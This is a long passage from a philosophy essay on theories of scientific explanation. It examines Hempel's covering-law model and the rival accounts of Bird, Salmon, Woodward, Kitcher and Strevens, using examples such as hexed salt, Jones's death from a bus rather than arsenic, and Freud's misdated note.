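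Hempel went further, suggesting that one might accept a DN explanation that cites a later event. According to Fermat's principle, light travelling from a point A in one medium to a point B in another takes the quickest path. We can use this principle to explain why a beam passed through a point C on the way, with its later arrival at B among the premises. Hempel thought that any uneasiness about this came from our familiarity with explanations in which earlier events bring about later ones. A philosopher who accepts explanations in either direction can dismiss the flagpole as a counterexample, but must then say that the balloon's shrinking and the rise in pressure explain each other equally well.

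### Bird's argument from defeating information

Bird draws a general conclusion from cases like these. He adds a pendulum example of his own, which uses the law relating the speed v of the bob at its lowest point to its height h at the top of the swing:

```
v = √(2gh)
```

Someone lifts a pendulum bob by 20 centimetres and lets go. Taking g as 10 m/s², we can derive that it passes the lowest point at 2 m/s, and the derivation explains why. A second bob hangs still until a neighbouring bob strikes it, as in a Newton's cradle. It sets off at 2 m/s and rises 20 centimetres. We can calculate its starting speed from that height in the same way, but it has that speed because of the blow, not because of the height it later reaches.

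According to Bird, four things are true of the derivations about Jones, the balloon and the second bob:

1. Each matches a good explanation in all relevant respects.
2. All its statements are true.
3. It does not explain its conclusion.
4. We know that it does not, because we have further information about what really explains the event.

He calls this further information defeating information. It is not in the derivation, since the argument about Jones includes nothing about a bus. To exclude such derivations we would need a condition that refers to the defeating information, but Bird holds that this information is itself about explanations. To find out whether one derivation explains an event, we would have to find out whether a rival explains it instead. The rival may fit the model too, but fitting the model is not enough, so we would have to look for rivals to the rival, and so on. The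 search could end only if the condition referred to all the information there is. But then we would no longer have a model in Hempel's sense, which is a pattern that an argument either fits or does not.

The first part of this argument seems right to me, with one reservation. The two pendulum derivations match only because they leave out the times. The first bob was at a height of 20 centimetres before it reached 2 m/s, and the second was at that height afterwards. A rule that the conditions must not be later than the event would exclude the second derivation without mentioning explanation. But the rule would help little, because it would still allow the derivations about Jones and the balloon. Jones ate the arsenic before he died, and the balloon's pressure and volume change together. The rule would also allow a derivation based on an example in David Lewis's *Causal Explanation*. Suppose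 that a beer advertisement could appear on my television only because of a broadcast that would also put it on yours, perhaps a moment later. Then we can derive its appearance on your television from its earlier appearance on mine, though neither caused the other.

The second part is less convincing. We may have learned that the arsenic does not explain Jones's death because someone told us what does, but this does not show that the relevant facts are about explanation. We can say that the arsenic had not yet damaged Jones's organs when his heart stopped, without using the word "explain".

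Bird himself says something like this later in the paper. The law about arsenic depends on more basic laws: arsenic stops enzymes from working, organs fail when their enzymes stop working, and acute organ failure ends in death. Smith went through these stages, but Jones did not. Bird proposes that a derived law explains an event only if the more basic laws behind it also apply to the case in the appropriate way. The physiological facts rule out the arsenic, and Bird remarks that knowing that the bus killed Jones would not be enough by itself to do so, since an event might have two independent explanations.

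The law about arsenic can hold of Jones even though the stages behind it did not occur. Each of the more basic laws needs an exception for people who die before the stage is complete, but the law about arsenic does not, because anyone who dies early also dies within 24 hours. So those who wanted a clause about interference were partly right, but it belongs in the more basic laws. The hospital lamp is similar, since the laws about the battery supplying current did not apply.

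Requiring the premises to cite causes need not be circular either. It would be circular for Hempel, given his analysis of causes, but Lewis points out that a defender of covering laws who is not also trying to define causation can restrict explanation to derivations that present causes or otherwise give information about them. Whether this restriction is correct is a separate question. Peter Railton (1978), who defended a version of the DN model for chance events, agreed that derivations from symptoms alone do not explain, but he refused to require causes in every case because he thought that some particular facts have non-causal explanations.

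Bird's argument is strongest on the direction of explanation. The more basic laws do not determine the direction, since the molecules in the balloon obey the same laws of motion whichever way we do the derivation. Bird also considered whether the whole system of laws could determine it. Frank Ramsey and Lewis developed a view on which the laws are the generalizations in the system that best combines simplicity with strength. Bird hoped that a system that accounted for each fact only once would give every derivation a direction. For the balloon, the depth would account for the pressure, and the pressure for the volume.

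This fails, as he acknowledges. At a constant temperature, the pressure of the air in the balloon fixes its volume and the volume fixes its pressure, so we can replace either with the other throughout the system. The resulting system, in which the depth accounts for the volume and the volume for the pressure, entails the same facts and is just as simple. Bird concludes that deductive relations among laws and facts are too weak to determine the direction of explanation.

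That is a serious result, but it does not show that every other condition would be circular. Both systems leave out physical facts about the balloon. The pressure five metres down is 50% higher than at the surface whether or not anyone puts a balloon there, and squeezing a balloon at the surface does not move it five metres down.

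## Tests for what is relevant

A test for explanatory relevance should exclude the spell from the explanation of why the salt dissolved, and the arsenic from the explanation of Jones's death. It should also keep the bus in the explanation of his death, which is harder. Philosophers have looked for such a test in statistics, physical processes, experiments and the way laws fit together. Several of their proposals work for the salt but fail for Jones, and at least one does the reverse.

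### Statistical relevance

In 1971 Salmon proposed that a factor helps to explain an outcome if it makes a difference to how probable the outcome is. Let A be a class of cases, B the outcome and C a factor, and write P(B | A, C) for the probability of B among those members of A that have C. Then C is statistically relevant to B within A if:

```
P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A)
```

Salmon took a probability to be a long-run frequency in a class, so we have to choose the class. Suppose we want to know how likely John Smith is to be alive in ten years. It matters that he is a 42-year-old American man, works as a steeplejack and has advanced lung cancer, because people in these classes survive at different rates. His eye colour and licence plate number do not matter. Hans Reichenbach had recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Salmon recommended the broadest class that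 is homogeneous, meaning that no further factor divides it into parts with different probabilities of the outcome.

We must be able to tell whether a factor is present without already knowing the outcome. Otherwise, hardly any class would be homogeneous. For example, among draws from an urn of coloured balls, "drawing a ball whose colour is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet" perfectly separates the red balls from the rest, but only because it is another way of saying "red".

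On this account, an explanation of why a member of A has B consists of the probability of B in A as a whole, a division of A into homogeneous cells with the probability of B in each, and the cell to which this member belongs. Take patients with a streptococcus infection, and suppose that only penicillin and the type of strain affect whether they recover quickly. With invented figures, the probabilities of a quick recovery might be:

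| | Non-resistant strain | Resistant strain |
|---|---|---|
| Treated with penicillin | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Untreated | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that half of all the patients are treated and have a non-resistant strain. The overall probability of a quick recovery is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Salmon required different cells to have different probabilities, so the three groups at 0.4 in the table form one cell, and the division has two cells in total. If a treated patient with a non-resistant strain recovers quickly, the explanation is that the probability is 0.65 overall, 0.9 in one cell and 0.4 in the other, and that she belongs to the cell at 0.9.

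Salmon also measured how far a class is from being homogeneous. He took the average squared difference between the overall probability and the probability in each member's cell, and multiplied it by four so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Here every difference is 0.25, so the result is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. It would be 1 only if half of the patients recovered quickly and no cell contained both patients who did and patients who didn't.

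Salmon accepted that a quick recovery can also be explained for a patient in the 0.4 cell, even though placing him in that cell lowers the probability of quick recovery from 0.65 to 0.4. He thought an explanation collects the relevant factors, whether they raise or lower the probability. One of his examples was paresis, a brain disorder that develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only in a small proportion of them. Nobody could have expected a particular patient with syphilis to develop paresis, but the syphilis surely helps to explain why he did.

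The drawback is that the same information explains both why one patient recovered quickly and why another patient in the same cell did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests avoiding this by saying that statistics explain why some groups recover more often than others, not why an individual recovered. The entry also gives reasons to doubt that medical classes are ever really homogeneous. Patients' immune systems and general health also matter, and no theory limits how many such factors there are.

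The test correctly classes the spell as irrelevant. Table salt always dissolves in water, so among samples of table salt the spell makes no difference to the probability. If we start instead from samples of all substances and treat "hexed table salt" as a single factor, this factor does change the probability, since many substances do not dissolve. But Salmon also required the remaining class to be homogeneous, and it is not, because it contains ordinary table salt, which always dissolves, and sand and gold, which never do. Once we divide that class further, ordinary salt has the same probability as hexed salt, so the two belong in one cell. The same reasoning rules out the invented word "hexalt", which the rule of deleting superfluous conditions from laws did not exclude.

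Unfortunately, sugar and baking soda always dissolve too, so they belong in the same cell. The explanation is then that the sample dissolved because it was salt, sugar, baking soda or something else that always dissolves.

Jones's death is a more serious problem. Among people in general, eating a pound of arsenic raises the probability of dying within 24 hours from almost 0 to 1, so the arsenic is relevant. Among people who have eaten that much arsenic, being hit by a bus makes no difference because the probability is already 1, and for the same reason the arsenic makes no difference among people hit by fast buses. Salmon's rule about cells puts all these people in one class, in which everyone dies. Knowing that Jones belongs to that class does not tell us what killed him, because the frequencies show how often people die after eating arsenic or being hit by a bus, not which process was completed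 in a particular case.

### The barometer and the storm

A sudden fall in a barometer reading makes a storm more probable but does not explain it. Salmon tried to exclude the barometer without using the notion of a cause. He borrowed from Reichenbach the idea that one factor can screen off another. D screens off C from B within A if:

```
P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C)
```

Once we know that atmospheric pressure has fallen across a region, a fall in the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. But if we know only that the reading has fallen, it still matters whether the pressure has, since the barometer may be faulty or, as Salmon suggested, graduate students may be playing a joke. He therefore ruled that the reading explains nothing once we can cite the pressure. In the same way, measles spots explain nothing once we can cite the virus.

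However, different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pressure would also screen off the barometer if the falling needle lowered the pressure and the low pressure then caused the storm. In that case the barometer would be a cause of the storm. Nobody believes that barometers cause storms, but these statistics don't rule it out.

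Real causal chains have the same pattern. A smaller dose of arsenic may kill some people and spare others, depending on whether it stops enough of their enzymes from working. Given the state of a person's enzymes, the dose makes no further difference to the probability of death. If we apply Salmon's rule strictly, the arsenic does not explain any of the deaths it causes. The rule should exclude symptoms without also excluding earlier causes in a chain.

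### Causal processes

By 1984 Salmon had decided that statistical relevance is only evidence for the causal relations that explain an event. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, sets out the theory of causation that Salmon adopted instead. It centers on causal processes, which are processes that can carry a mark. A baseball in flight is a causal process because if a pitcher scuffs it with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball as it flies. A spot of light sweeping across a wall from a rotating laser is not a causal process. If someone holds a filter in front of one part of the wall, the spot dims there and is bright again as soon as it has passed.

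A process transmits a mark from one point to another if a single local interaction changes a characteristic that would otherwise have stayed the same, and the change persists at every stage without further intervention. Two processes interact causally when they meet and each undergoes a lasting change that would not otherwise have occurred, as when two cars collide and both drive away with bent fenders. On this theory, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it.

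In the example of the hospital lamp with a backup battery, current flows to the lamp from the mains and not from the battery. Tracing the current shows which of the two explains the light, something statistics could not do. The theory also helps with Jones, since we can trace his crushed chest back to the bus, while the poisoning never got as far as organ failure. But the arsenic was inside him when he died and may already have begun to react with his body. It is therefore part of the physical history of his death, and we need a further reason to leave it out.

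Hitchcock shows that the theory lacks such a reason. Suppose the witch touches the salt with her wand while casting the spell. The touch is a genuine causal interaction, and so is a man's digestion of birth control pills.

In Hitchcock's main example, a pool player chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and leaves a blue spot on it. The ball carries both marks with it, and either would be enough to make the moving ball a causal process. But only the momentum explains why the eight ball went into the pocket. If we trace the cue, the two balls and their collisions, we get the same processes whether we think the momentum or the chalk mattered. Hitchcock concludes that relevance holds between *properties*, whereas a map of processes picks out only regions of space and time.

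Salmon revised the theory in 1994, partly to avoid relying on claims about what would have happened otherwise. In the new version, a causal process transmits a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. Blue spots are not conserved quantities, but a rolling ball also has angular momentum and charge, and Hitchcock notes that these did not put the eight ball in the pocket either. Listing the conserved quantities in a man's body is also unlikely to explain why he did not become pregnant. Even some shadows count as causal processes under the new definition. A shadow of constant size that moves across a uniformly charged metal plate always covers the same amount of charge, so it transmits that charge.

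James Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, raised a different problem, about systems with very many parts. Nobody can trace every molecule in a container of gas, but saying only that the gas's behaviour somehow results from collisions between its molecules is a trivial explanation. Physicists instead make general assumptions about the forces between molecules and the distribution of their speeds, and derive the gas's behaviour from these. The derivation leaves out almost all of the individual processes, and Woodward asks on what grounds a defender of the theory could count it as describing a mechanism while rejecting the trivial explanation.

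Tracing every molecule in a gas would not be an ideal way to explain its final pressure, even if we could do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost any other arrangement of the molecules, with the same initial volume, temperature and pressure, would have led to the same final pressure. A list of the actual paths omits this fact, which seems important to why the gas reached that pressure. Similarly, when a freeze drives up the price of oranges, some customers pay in cash and others by credit card. These payments are part of how the market works, but how people paid has almost nothing to do with why the price rose.

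In 1997 Salmon conceded that causal processes are not enough and suggested requiring statistical relevance as well. This would exclude the chalk, assuming that shots with the same momentum succeed equally often with and without a blue spot on the ball. It would not help with Jones, because physical processes connect him with both the arsenic and the bus, and both are statistically relevant to death among people in general.

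### Interventions

We can also ask what would have happened if the factor had been different. Hitchcock observes that the answers agree with our judgments about all the standard examples. The salt would have dissolved without the spell, and the eight ball would have gone into the pocket without the blue spot.

Salmon had come close to this idea in 1971, in an example about a theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady eat spoiled food and fall ill, and the manager cancels the performance. Salmon wanted the food to screen off the cancellation from the illnesses, because the cancellation does not explain why the actors fell ill. But the food alone does not do this, since even if we know that both actors ate it, learning of the cancellation makes it more probable that both fell ill. Salmon therefore brought in experiments in which the manager cancels the performance, or finds substitutes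 and lets it go on, whether or not the actors are ill. Under these conditions, learning of the cancellation would not change the probability that the actors were ill.

Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) develops a general criterion along these lines. Leaving aside some refinements, a factor C is relevant to an outcome E if some intervention on C would change E or its probability. Not every change to C is an intervention. An intervention must:

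1. fix C by itself, so that the usual causes of C no longer affect it;
2. affect E only through C, if it affects E at all;
3. be statistically independent of other factors that affect E without going through C.

Pushing a barometer needle down by hand is an intervention on the reading, and it does not cause a storm. Waiting for a day when the needle falls by itself is not an intervention, because the low pressure that moves the needle also affects the weather. The criterion also gives the direction of explanation in the flagpole example. We can lengthen the shadow without changing the pole's height by making the ground slope away from the pole, whereas making the pole taller would lengthen the shadow.

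When someone takes a balloon under water, changing the water pressure changes the balloon's volume, but squeezing the balloon does not change the pressure of the surrounding water. So the water pressure is relevant to the volume, and not the other way round. Squeezing the balloon can, however, raise the pressure of the air inside it. The criterion therefore works best here if we cite the depth or the water pressure, which accounts for both the volume and the pressure of the air.

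The criterion is easy to apply to the salt if we vary the right factors. Without the spell, the salt still dissolves. If we keep the salt dry, or put sand in the water instead, nothing dissolves. But suppose we ask what would happen if the sample were not hexalt. It could fail to be hexalt because no spell was cast on it, in which case it would dissolve, or because it was sand, in which case it would not. The question has no definite answer until we separate the two properties that "hexalt" combines, so this criterion also depends on a sensible choice of factors.

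The simplest version of the test leaves nothing to explain Jones's death. If he had not eaten the arsenic, the bus would still have killed him, so the arsenic is irrelevant, as it should be. But if the bus had missed him, the arsenic would have killed him within 24 hours, so the bus is irrelevant too.

For cases of pre-emption, Woodward adds that we should examine one causal route at a time while holding factors off that route as they actually were. The arsenic never made Jones's organs fail, because the bus killed him first. We hold this fact fixed by imagining, for instance, that someone had given him an antidote. If we then remove the bus, Jones lives, so the bus is relevant. To test the arsenic, we hold the collision fixed and remove the arsenic. Jones still dies, so the arsenic is irrelevant.

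This works only if we consider the state of Jones's organs separately. If we considered only the arsenic, the bus and the death, Jones would still die if we removed either the arsenic or the bus and held the other fixed. The additional requirement therefore assumes that we know something about how arsenic kills. Cases in which two processes are both completed, such as two bullets reaching a man's heart at the same moment, need another rule, which lets us imagine one bullet absent while we test the other. Without some restriction, this rule would count the arsenic as a cause again. Woodward's version avoids this by forbidding changes that would alter what happened along the route we are testing. Removing the bus would be such a change, because the arsenic would then have destroyed Jones's organs.

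The criterion also explains relevance in causal terms, since an intervention itself causes a change. Woodward accepts this, but argues that to find out whether C affects E we need to know only about some other causal relations, so the test can still tell us something new. That seems right, although the criterion would still have been circular for Hempel.

### Unification

Philip Kitcher's account, set out most fully in 1989, is closer to Hempel's aims. Kitcher held that explanations are derivations and that our causal judgments come from our efforts to unify what we know. His basic unit is the argument pattern, a template with instructions for filling it in. One template contains the sentence "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", meaning that organisms with two copies of A develop P. The instructions are to replace A with the name of a version of a gene and P with the name of a trait, such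 as sickle cell anaemia.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher held that one set of argument patterns unifies our beliefs better than another to the extent that it contains fewer patterns, its patterns are more stringent (they place tighter restrictions on the arguments that fit them), and we can derive more conclusions from it. On his account, a derivation explains its conclusion if its pattern belongs to the set that does best overall. Yunus Prasetya later applied this account to neural networks.

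The best set does not include the generalization about hexed salt. If we replaced the generalization about table salt with it, we could no longer derive that ordinary salt dissolves. If we kept both, we would have an extra pattern but no new conclusions. Kitcher treated the flagpole similarly. We already derive the dimensions of objects from how they came into being and what has happened to them since. A pattern for deriving dimensions from shadows would add nothing, and it could not replace the existing pattern because many objects do not cast enough shadows.

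The account's implications for Jones are less clear. A pattern for deriving deaths from poisonings is useful because of people like Smith, who did die of arsenic, but the derivation about Jones fits the same pattern. Kitcher could exclude Jones by requiring the derivation to include each stage by which the poison kills. This pattern would be more stringent, but the shorter one is simpler to apply and covers the same poisonings. Kitcher gave no general way to weigh his criteria against one another, so they do not settle which pattern we should use.

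Kitcher's treatment of the flagpole also depends on the accident that not every object casts enough shadows for us to work out all its dimensions. Even if every object did, the shadows would not explain the dimensions. Eric Barnes gave a better example in 1992. We can derive the planets' positions next year from their present positions and velocities, their masses and Newton's laws. We can equally derive their present positions from their positions and velocities next year. There are as many derivations in one direction as in the other, and they use the same laws and the same kinds of premises. All three criteria therefore give a tie, yet we normally think that the earlier positions explain the later ones. Kitcher could not reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation, because he claimed to recover our ordinary causal judgments from unification.

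Kitcher's account also has trouble with explanations that are good but not the best. Galileo's law of free fall unifies less than Newton's theory, but derivations from it still explain. If less unifying derivations can explain, then the one about hexed salt might merely be a poor explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that to exclude it, Kitcher needs a "winner-take-all" view, on which only the most unifying set of derivations explains anything. That view would also exclude derivations from Galileo's law.

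A description can also be economical without being explanatory. Psychologists can summarize the results of ten intelligence tests by how strongly each test is related to one common factor. From those ten numbers they can derive the correlations between all 45 pairs of tests, but we cannot learn from this derivation alone what causes people to do well on the tests.

### Bird's two structural proposals

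Bird's first proposal, like Kitcher's, makes the status of a derivation depend on a whole system. Bird takes the system from Ramsey and Lewis and asks us to imagine an omniscient being who builds it from all the particular facts. The system should be simple and strong and cover as many facts as possible, but Bird's double-counting rule gives no extra credit for covering the same fact twice. A derivation explains a fact if it contributed to the construction of the system.

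The rule is meant to exclude accidental generalizations. Suppose everyone on a London bus eats Italian food within the next 48 hours. One passenger has a business lunch at a restaurant her clients chose, another has pizza with friends while watching football, and a third eats Italian food every day. Each meal can be explained without mentioning the bus, so the generalization about the passengers is superfluous to the system. The generalization about hexed salt is superfluous for a similar reason, since the law about table salt already covers every sample. But it still follows from the system, and on Lewis's definition any general truth that follows from the best system is also a law. To exclude the spell, we therefore have to say that the derivation contributed nothing to the system, rather than that its generalization is not a law.

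Jones's death falls under both the law about arsenic and the law about buses. The double-counting rule implies that one of these laws is enough, but not which one. It also does not determine the direction of explanation in the balloon case.

Bird's second proposal, which appeals to the stages of poisoning, is that the more basic laws on which a derived law "supervenes" must also apply to the case. He requires only that enough of them apply to support the derived law, because a derived law might rest on alternatives. For example, if everything that is F or G is also Q because all F are Q and all G are Q, a particular case needs to fall under only one of the two more basic laws.

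Bird's requirement excludes the derivation about Jones and the arsenic but allows the one about hexed salt. The generalization about hexed salt follows from the laws about ions and water molecules, which apply to a hexed sample as to any other. The deletion rule excludes the hexed salt derivation but allows the one about Jones. Bird offers his requirement only as a necessary condition, so the hexed salt case is no objection to it. But the two results suggest combining a rule about the underlying process with a rule about superfluous premises.

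### Removing what the derivation does not need

Michael Strevens combines two such rules in his book *Depth* (2008). He starts by deriving the event from true premises, including causal laws, and requires the steps of the derivation to follow the causal process that produced the event. Next, he removes every premise the derivation doesn't need. He then makes the remaining premises less specific, as far as he can without losing the conclusion. The remaining factors are the ones that made a difference.

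To explain why the salt dissolves, we might begin with a derivation that includes the crystal structure, the way water molecules pull the ions apart, the temperature and amount of water, and the witch's hat and wand. The derivation works without the hat and wand, so we remove them. We can also replace the exact temperature and amount of water with ranges. We cannot start with the short derivation from the law about hexed salt, because it does not describe how the salt dissolves. Renaming hexed salt "hexalt" does not help, because a law about hexalt does not describe any stage of the process either.

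A derivation of Jones's death from the arsenic would have to include the false premise that the arsenic made his organs fail. For the bus, we can give a derivation with true premises that runs from the collision through the crushed chest to the death. We leave out the arsenic and replace the speed of 60 km/h with any speed high enough to have the same effect. We never have to ask whether the arsenic would have killed Jones anyway. This is an advantage over the test of interventions, which needed a special provision for the bus.

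Making premises less specific could turn "This is salt" into "This is salt or sugar". To prevent this, Strevens requires that the cases an explanation covers involve similar causal processes. Water separates the ions of salt but leaves sugar molecules whole, which is a reason not to group them together. How similar the processes have to be is partly a matter of judgment.

The procedure also presupposes causal relations. Strevens thinks several theories of causation could supply them, but his removal rule does not determine which way causation runs between, for example, a pole and its shadow. We can use it to select what matters once we know which processes were involved.

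### Adding to subsumption or replacing it

Hempel requires that we derive the event from laws, and Kitcher, Strevens and Bird each add a condition. For Kitcher, the derivation must belong to the most unifying set. For Strevens, it must follow the causal process and contain nothing superfluous. For Bird, it must have the right place in the system of laws, or the right support from more basic laws. Bird keeps the idea of bringing events under laws but gives up hope of a *model* of explanation.

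Salmon replaced derivation in 1971 with a set of relevant factors and their probabilities, and in 1984 with an account of how the event fits into a network of causes. Woodward's 2003 theory also drops the requirement that an explanation cite a law. For Woodward, a generalization can help explain an event if it would still hold under some interventions, even if it has exceptions elsewhere. Someone who says that her knee knocked over the ink has partly explained the spill without citing a law, because the ink would have stayed in the bottle if her knee had missed the table.

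However, we can use statistical relevance or interventions as the test without replacing derivation. Salmon pointed out that a revised version of Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, applied to deductive explanations as well, would exclude the spell, because we would have to use the broadest class that satisfies the requirement. He replaced derivation anyway because he thought that improbable events such as paresis have explanations, and that an argument that they were to be expected could not provide them.

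Woodward's early work also kept the derivation. Hitchcock quotes a requirement from 1979 that the law in an explanation must contain variables whose values we can change to derive different outcomes. Newton's law of gravitation meets this requirement. The generalization about hexed salt does not, but neither does the ordinary one about table salt, so the requirement excludes the explanation we wanted to keep along with the spell. Strevens's procedure avoids that result and still derives the event from laws. The salt and Jones examples therefore give us a reason to add to Hempel's conditions, but not to abandon derivation. The case for abandoning it depends on improbable events and on whether an explanation like the one about the ink is complete without a law.

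## Which aspect of the event is explained

From the motions of the earth and the moon, an astronomer can derive that a total solar eclipse occurred on July 20, 1963, and every premise of the derivation may be relevant. But the derivation doesn't explain why totality lasted as long as it did, because its conclusion is only that there was an eclipse. A critic can object to the DN model on the ground that the event has been brought under laws and this question is still open. Hempel's answer depends on what he allowed as an explanandum.

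### Events and sentences

Hempel treated an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why is it the case that p?", where "p" stands for a sentence. "The length of copper rod r increased between 9.00 and 9.01 a.m." can replace "p", but "the assassination of Leon Trotsky" and "the eruption of Vesuvius in A.D. 79" cannot, because they are noun phrases. A noun phrase of this kind picks out an event without indicating which of its features we have in mind, whereas a sentence ascribes a particular feature to it.

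Hempel called an event that we pick out with a noun phrase a concrete event. A complete explanation of a concrete event would presumably account for every aspect of it. He argued that this is impossible because the event has infinitely many aspects, so we cannot even describe it completely. A full description of the eruption of Vesuvius would have to give its exact time, the path of the lava, and the temperature, pressure and density at every point. It would also have to cover all the people and animals involved, down to the fact that the remains of certain victims are now in a museum in Naples. Hempel included even the literature about the eruption, since he saw no clear way to decide which facts are not aspects of it.

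Explaining every aspect of an event is difficult less because there are infinitely many aspects than because they have no boundary. Galileo's law and the moment of release entail where a falling stone is at each of infinitely many instants. But explaining why the remains are in Naples would take a history of archaeology, and we can't tell from the phrase "the eruption of Vesuvius" whether to include one.

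We can state each aspect of an event in a sentence, such as that the eruption of Vesuvius lasted a certain number of hours or that it killed more than 1,000 people in Pompeii. For Hempel, these aspects are what we can sensibly ask someone to explain. When historians explain the abdication of Edward VIII, they explain only certain aspects of it, and the context of the inquiry determines which.

Hempel rejected Friedrich Hayek's view that we only ever explain *kinds* of events. An explanation accounts for what a sentence states, and "total solar eclipse", the name of a kind, is no more a sentence than "the eruption of Vesuvius" is. An astronomer explains why an eclipse occurred on a particular date, and the date makes this a unique and unrepeatable occurrence. An explanation of eclipses in general is one that would account for any instance.

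### Freud's misdated note

Sigmund Freud once found a wrong date in his business notes. Under the correct date in September, he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in brackets. He had recently come back from vacation ready for work but had few patients. A letter waiting for him had announced that one patient would arrive on October 20. Freud concluded that he had wished she were already there, and that the slip expressed this wish by moving the date forward a month.

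He stated no law. Hempel supplied one, while granting that it was probably more definite than anything Freud would have asserted:

- L: If someone with a strong wish makes a slip of the pen, tongue or memory, the slip takes a form that expresses the wish.
- C₁: Freud had a strong wish that the patient were already there.
- C₂: Freud made a slip of the pen.
- E: Freud wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under the September date.

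E does not follow. The premises entail only a weaker sentence:

- E′: Freud made a slip that expressed his wish.

Freud could also have expressed the wish by, for example, writing the patient's name among that day's appointments. Let W be the class of slips that express the wish and F the class of slips that consist in writing that date in that place. Every slip in F is also in W, but not the other way round. The argument shows only that Freud's slip is in W, while E puts it in F. Hempel called such an argument a partial explanation. In a deductively complete explanation, the premises entail the explanandum exactly as stated, and every DN explanation is complete in this sense.

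The same premises therefore give a complete explanation of E′ and a partial explanation of E. But C₂ presupposes that Freud made a slip, so even for E′ the argument explains only the form of the slip, not why he made one.

Hempel thought that many explanations in psychoanalysis and history are at best partial and claim to explain more than they do. One of his own examples has this fault. He explained why farmers left the Dust Bowl for California by citing drought and sandstorms, and suggested as the law that populations tend to migrate to regions with better living conditions. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, William Dray objects that a historian would reject a more specific law about farmers and dry land, and that the more general we make the law to avoid this, the harder it is to think of anything it rules out. The general law also fails to explain why the farmers went to California in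 particular. Even if populations always moved to better regions, it would follow only that the farmers went somewhere better.

In a footnote, Hempel warned that partial explanations are easy to construct. Suppose that b has any two properties, F and G, and that we have a DN explanation of why b is F. Its premises entail that b is F, so they also entail that b is F or G. Except in trivial cases, some things that are F or G are not G. The premises therefore put b in a wider class than the things that are G, just as Freud's premises put his case in a wider class, and by the formal definition they partially explain why b is G. If a sample of salt dissolved and also came in a blue jar, then by this definition a DN explanation of why it dissolved partially explains why it came in a blue jar.

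Hempel remarked that such arguments can completely lack merit, but he did not try to say what separates them from illuminating ones. Probabilities can help here. Suppose that half of all the samples in a laboratory dissolve, that one in ten comes in a blue jar, and that the two properties are independent:

```
P(dissolves or blue jar)            = 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55
P(blue jar | dissolves or blue jar) = 0.1 / 0.55       ≈ 0.18
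P(blue jar | dissolves)             = 0.1
```

If we knew only that the sample dissolved or came in a blue jar, a blue jar would be more likely. But the premises entail that the sample dissolved, and knowing this returns the probability of a blue jar to 0.1. Freud's premises, by contrast, exclude all the slips that would not have expressed the wish, which makes the actual slip more likely. We could therefore require the premises as a whole, and not just the weaker sentence they entail, to raise the probability of the explanandum. This requirement excludes the blue jar, but it is a version of Salmon's test of statistical relevance and has the same problem with barometers.

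### Descriptions that no law contains

The law about slips at least has a conclusion about slips, but we often describe an event in words that do not appear in any law. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, Davidson (2001) imagines a hurricane that causes a catastrophe. Tuesday's *Times* reports the hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe on page 13. So the event reported on page 5 of the *Times* caused the event reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events of those kinds, and Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes. The laws we would need to predict the damage precisely would not include either concept.

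Davidson held that causation relates events, however we describe them. If a fall from a ladder caused Smith's death, and Smith was the first man to land on the moon, then the fall caused the death of the first man to land on the moon. A law, however, is a statement that applies to an event only under some descriptions. Explanations typically relate statements rather than events. Someone might say that a structure collapsed not because a bolt gave way, but because it gave way so suddenly. The bolt gave way only once, so the speaker can't be choosing between two events. On Davidson's reading, the speaker is saying which fact about the bolt explains the collapse.

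This distinction allowed Davidson to reconcile two views of causal claims. Hume held that a claim like "A caused B" requires a law, whereas C. J. Ducasse held that it entails none and that we can know it without knowing any. According to Davidson, the claim entails that some law covers the two events under some descriptions, but it does not entail any particular law. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without being able to state the law. That law would be quantitative and would use very different concepts, so "Fragile things tend to break when struck hard enough" is not a rough version of it.

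Davidson called a generalization homonomic if we can make it more precise by adding conditions in the same vocabulary, and heteronomic if the precise law requires a different vocabulary. He supposed that most practical knowledge and much of science are heteronomic.

To explain an event that we have described in the wrong terms, we can describe it again. Suppose there was a catastrophe in a village last week. We redescribe it as an avalanche, and there are rough statistical laws about avalanches: they tend to occur when heavy snow falls after a period of melting and freezing, because the new snow does not bind to the old. A still more precise description might let us explain why the avalanche came when it did and covered the area it did. If we had strict laws for such events, the argument would run:

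1. By the laws and the conditions, exactly one event of kind G occurred at time t.
2. The catastrophe was that event.
3. So the catastrophe occurred.

### Nickles's two problems

In *Covering Law Explanation*, Thomas Nickles (1971) argued that we explain events under descriptions, and that these descriptions in a sense go beyond those in the laws. He raised this as a problem for Hempel in a weak and a strong form, which he called weak and strong intensionality. A context is intensional if replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a true statement into a false one. In one of Davidson's examples, Oedipus intentionally struck a rude old man. The old man was his father, but Oedipus did not intentionally strike his father.

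Nickles held that the weak problem is "apparently solved by a simple logical move", although Hempel's model needs modifying to allow it. The move is probably the one in Davidson's argument about the catastrophe. If the laws entail only that there was an avalanche, "The catastrophe occurred" does not follow, so the derivation fails Hempel's first condition. The sentence does follow if we add the premise that the catastrophe was the avalanche.

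On Bertrand Russell's standard analysis of phrases with "the", the added premise, "The catastrophe was the avalanche", already entails that there was a catastrophe. The derivation then does not need the law, so it fails Hempel's second condition instead. We can avoid this by making the premise conditional: "If exactly one avalanche of this kind struck the village that morning, it was a catastrophe." The conditional does not entail that anything happened, so the derivation needs the law again.

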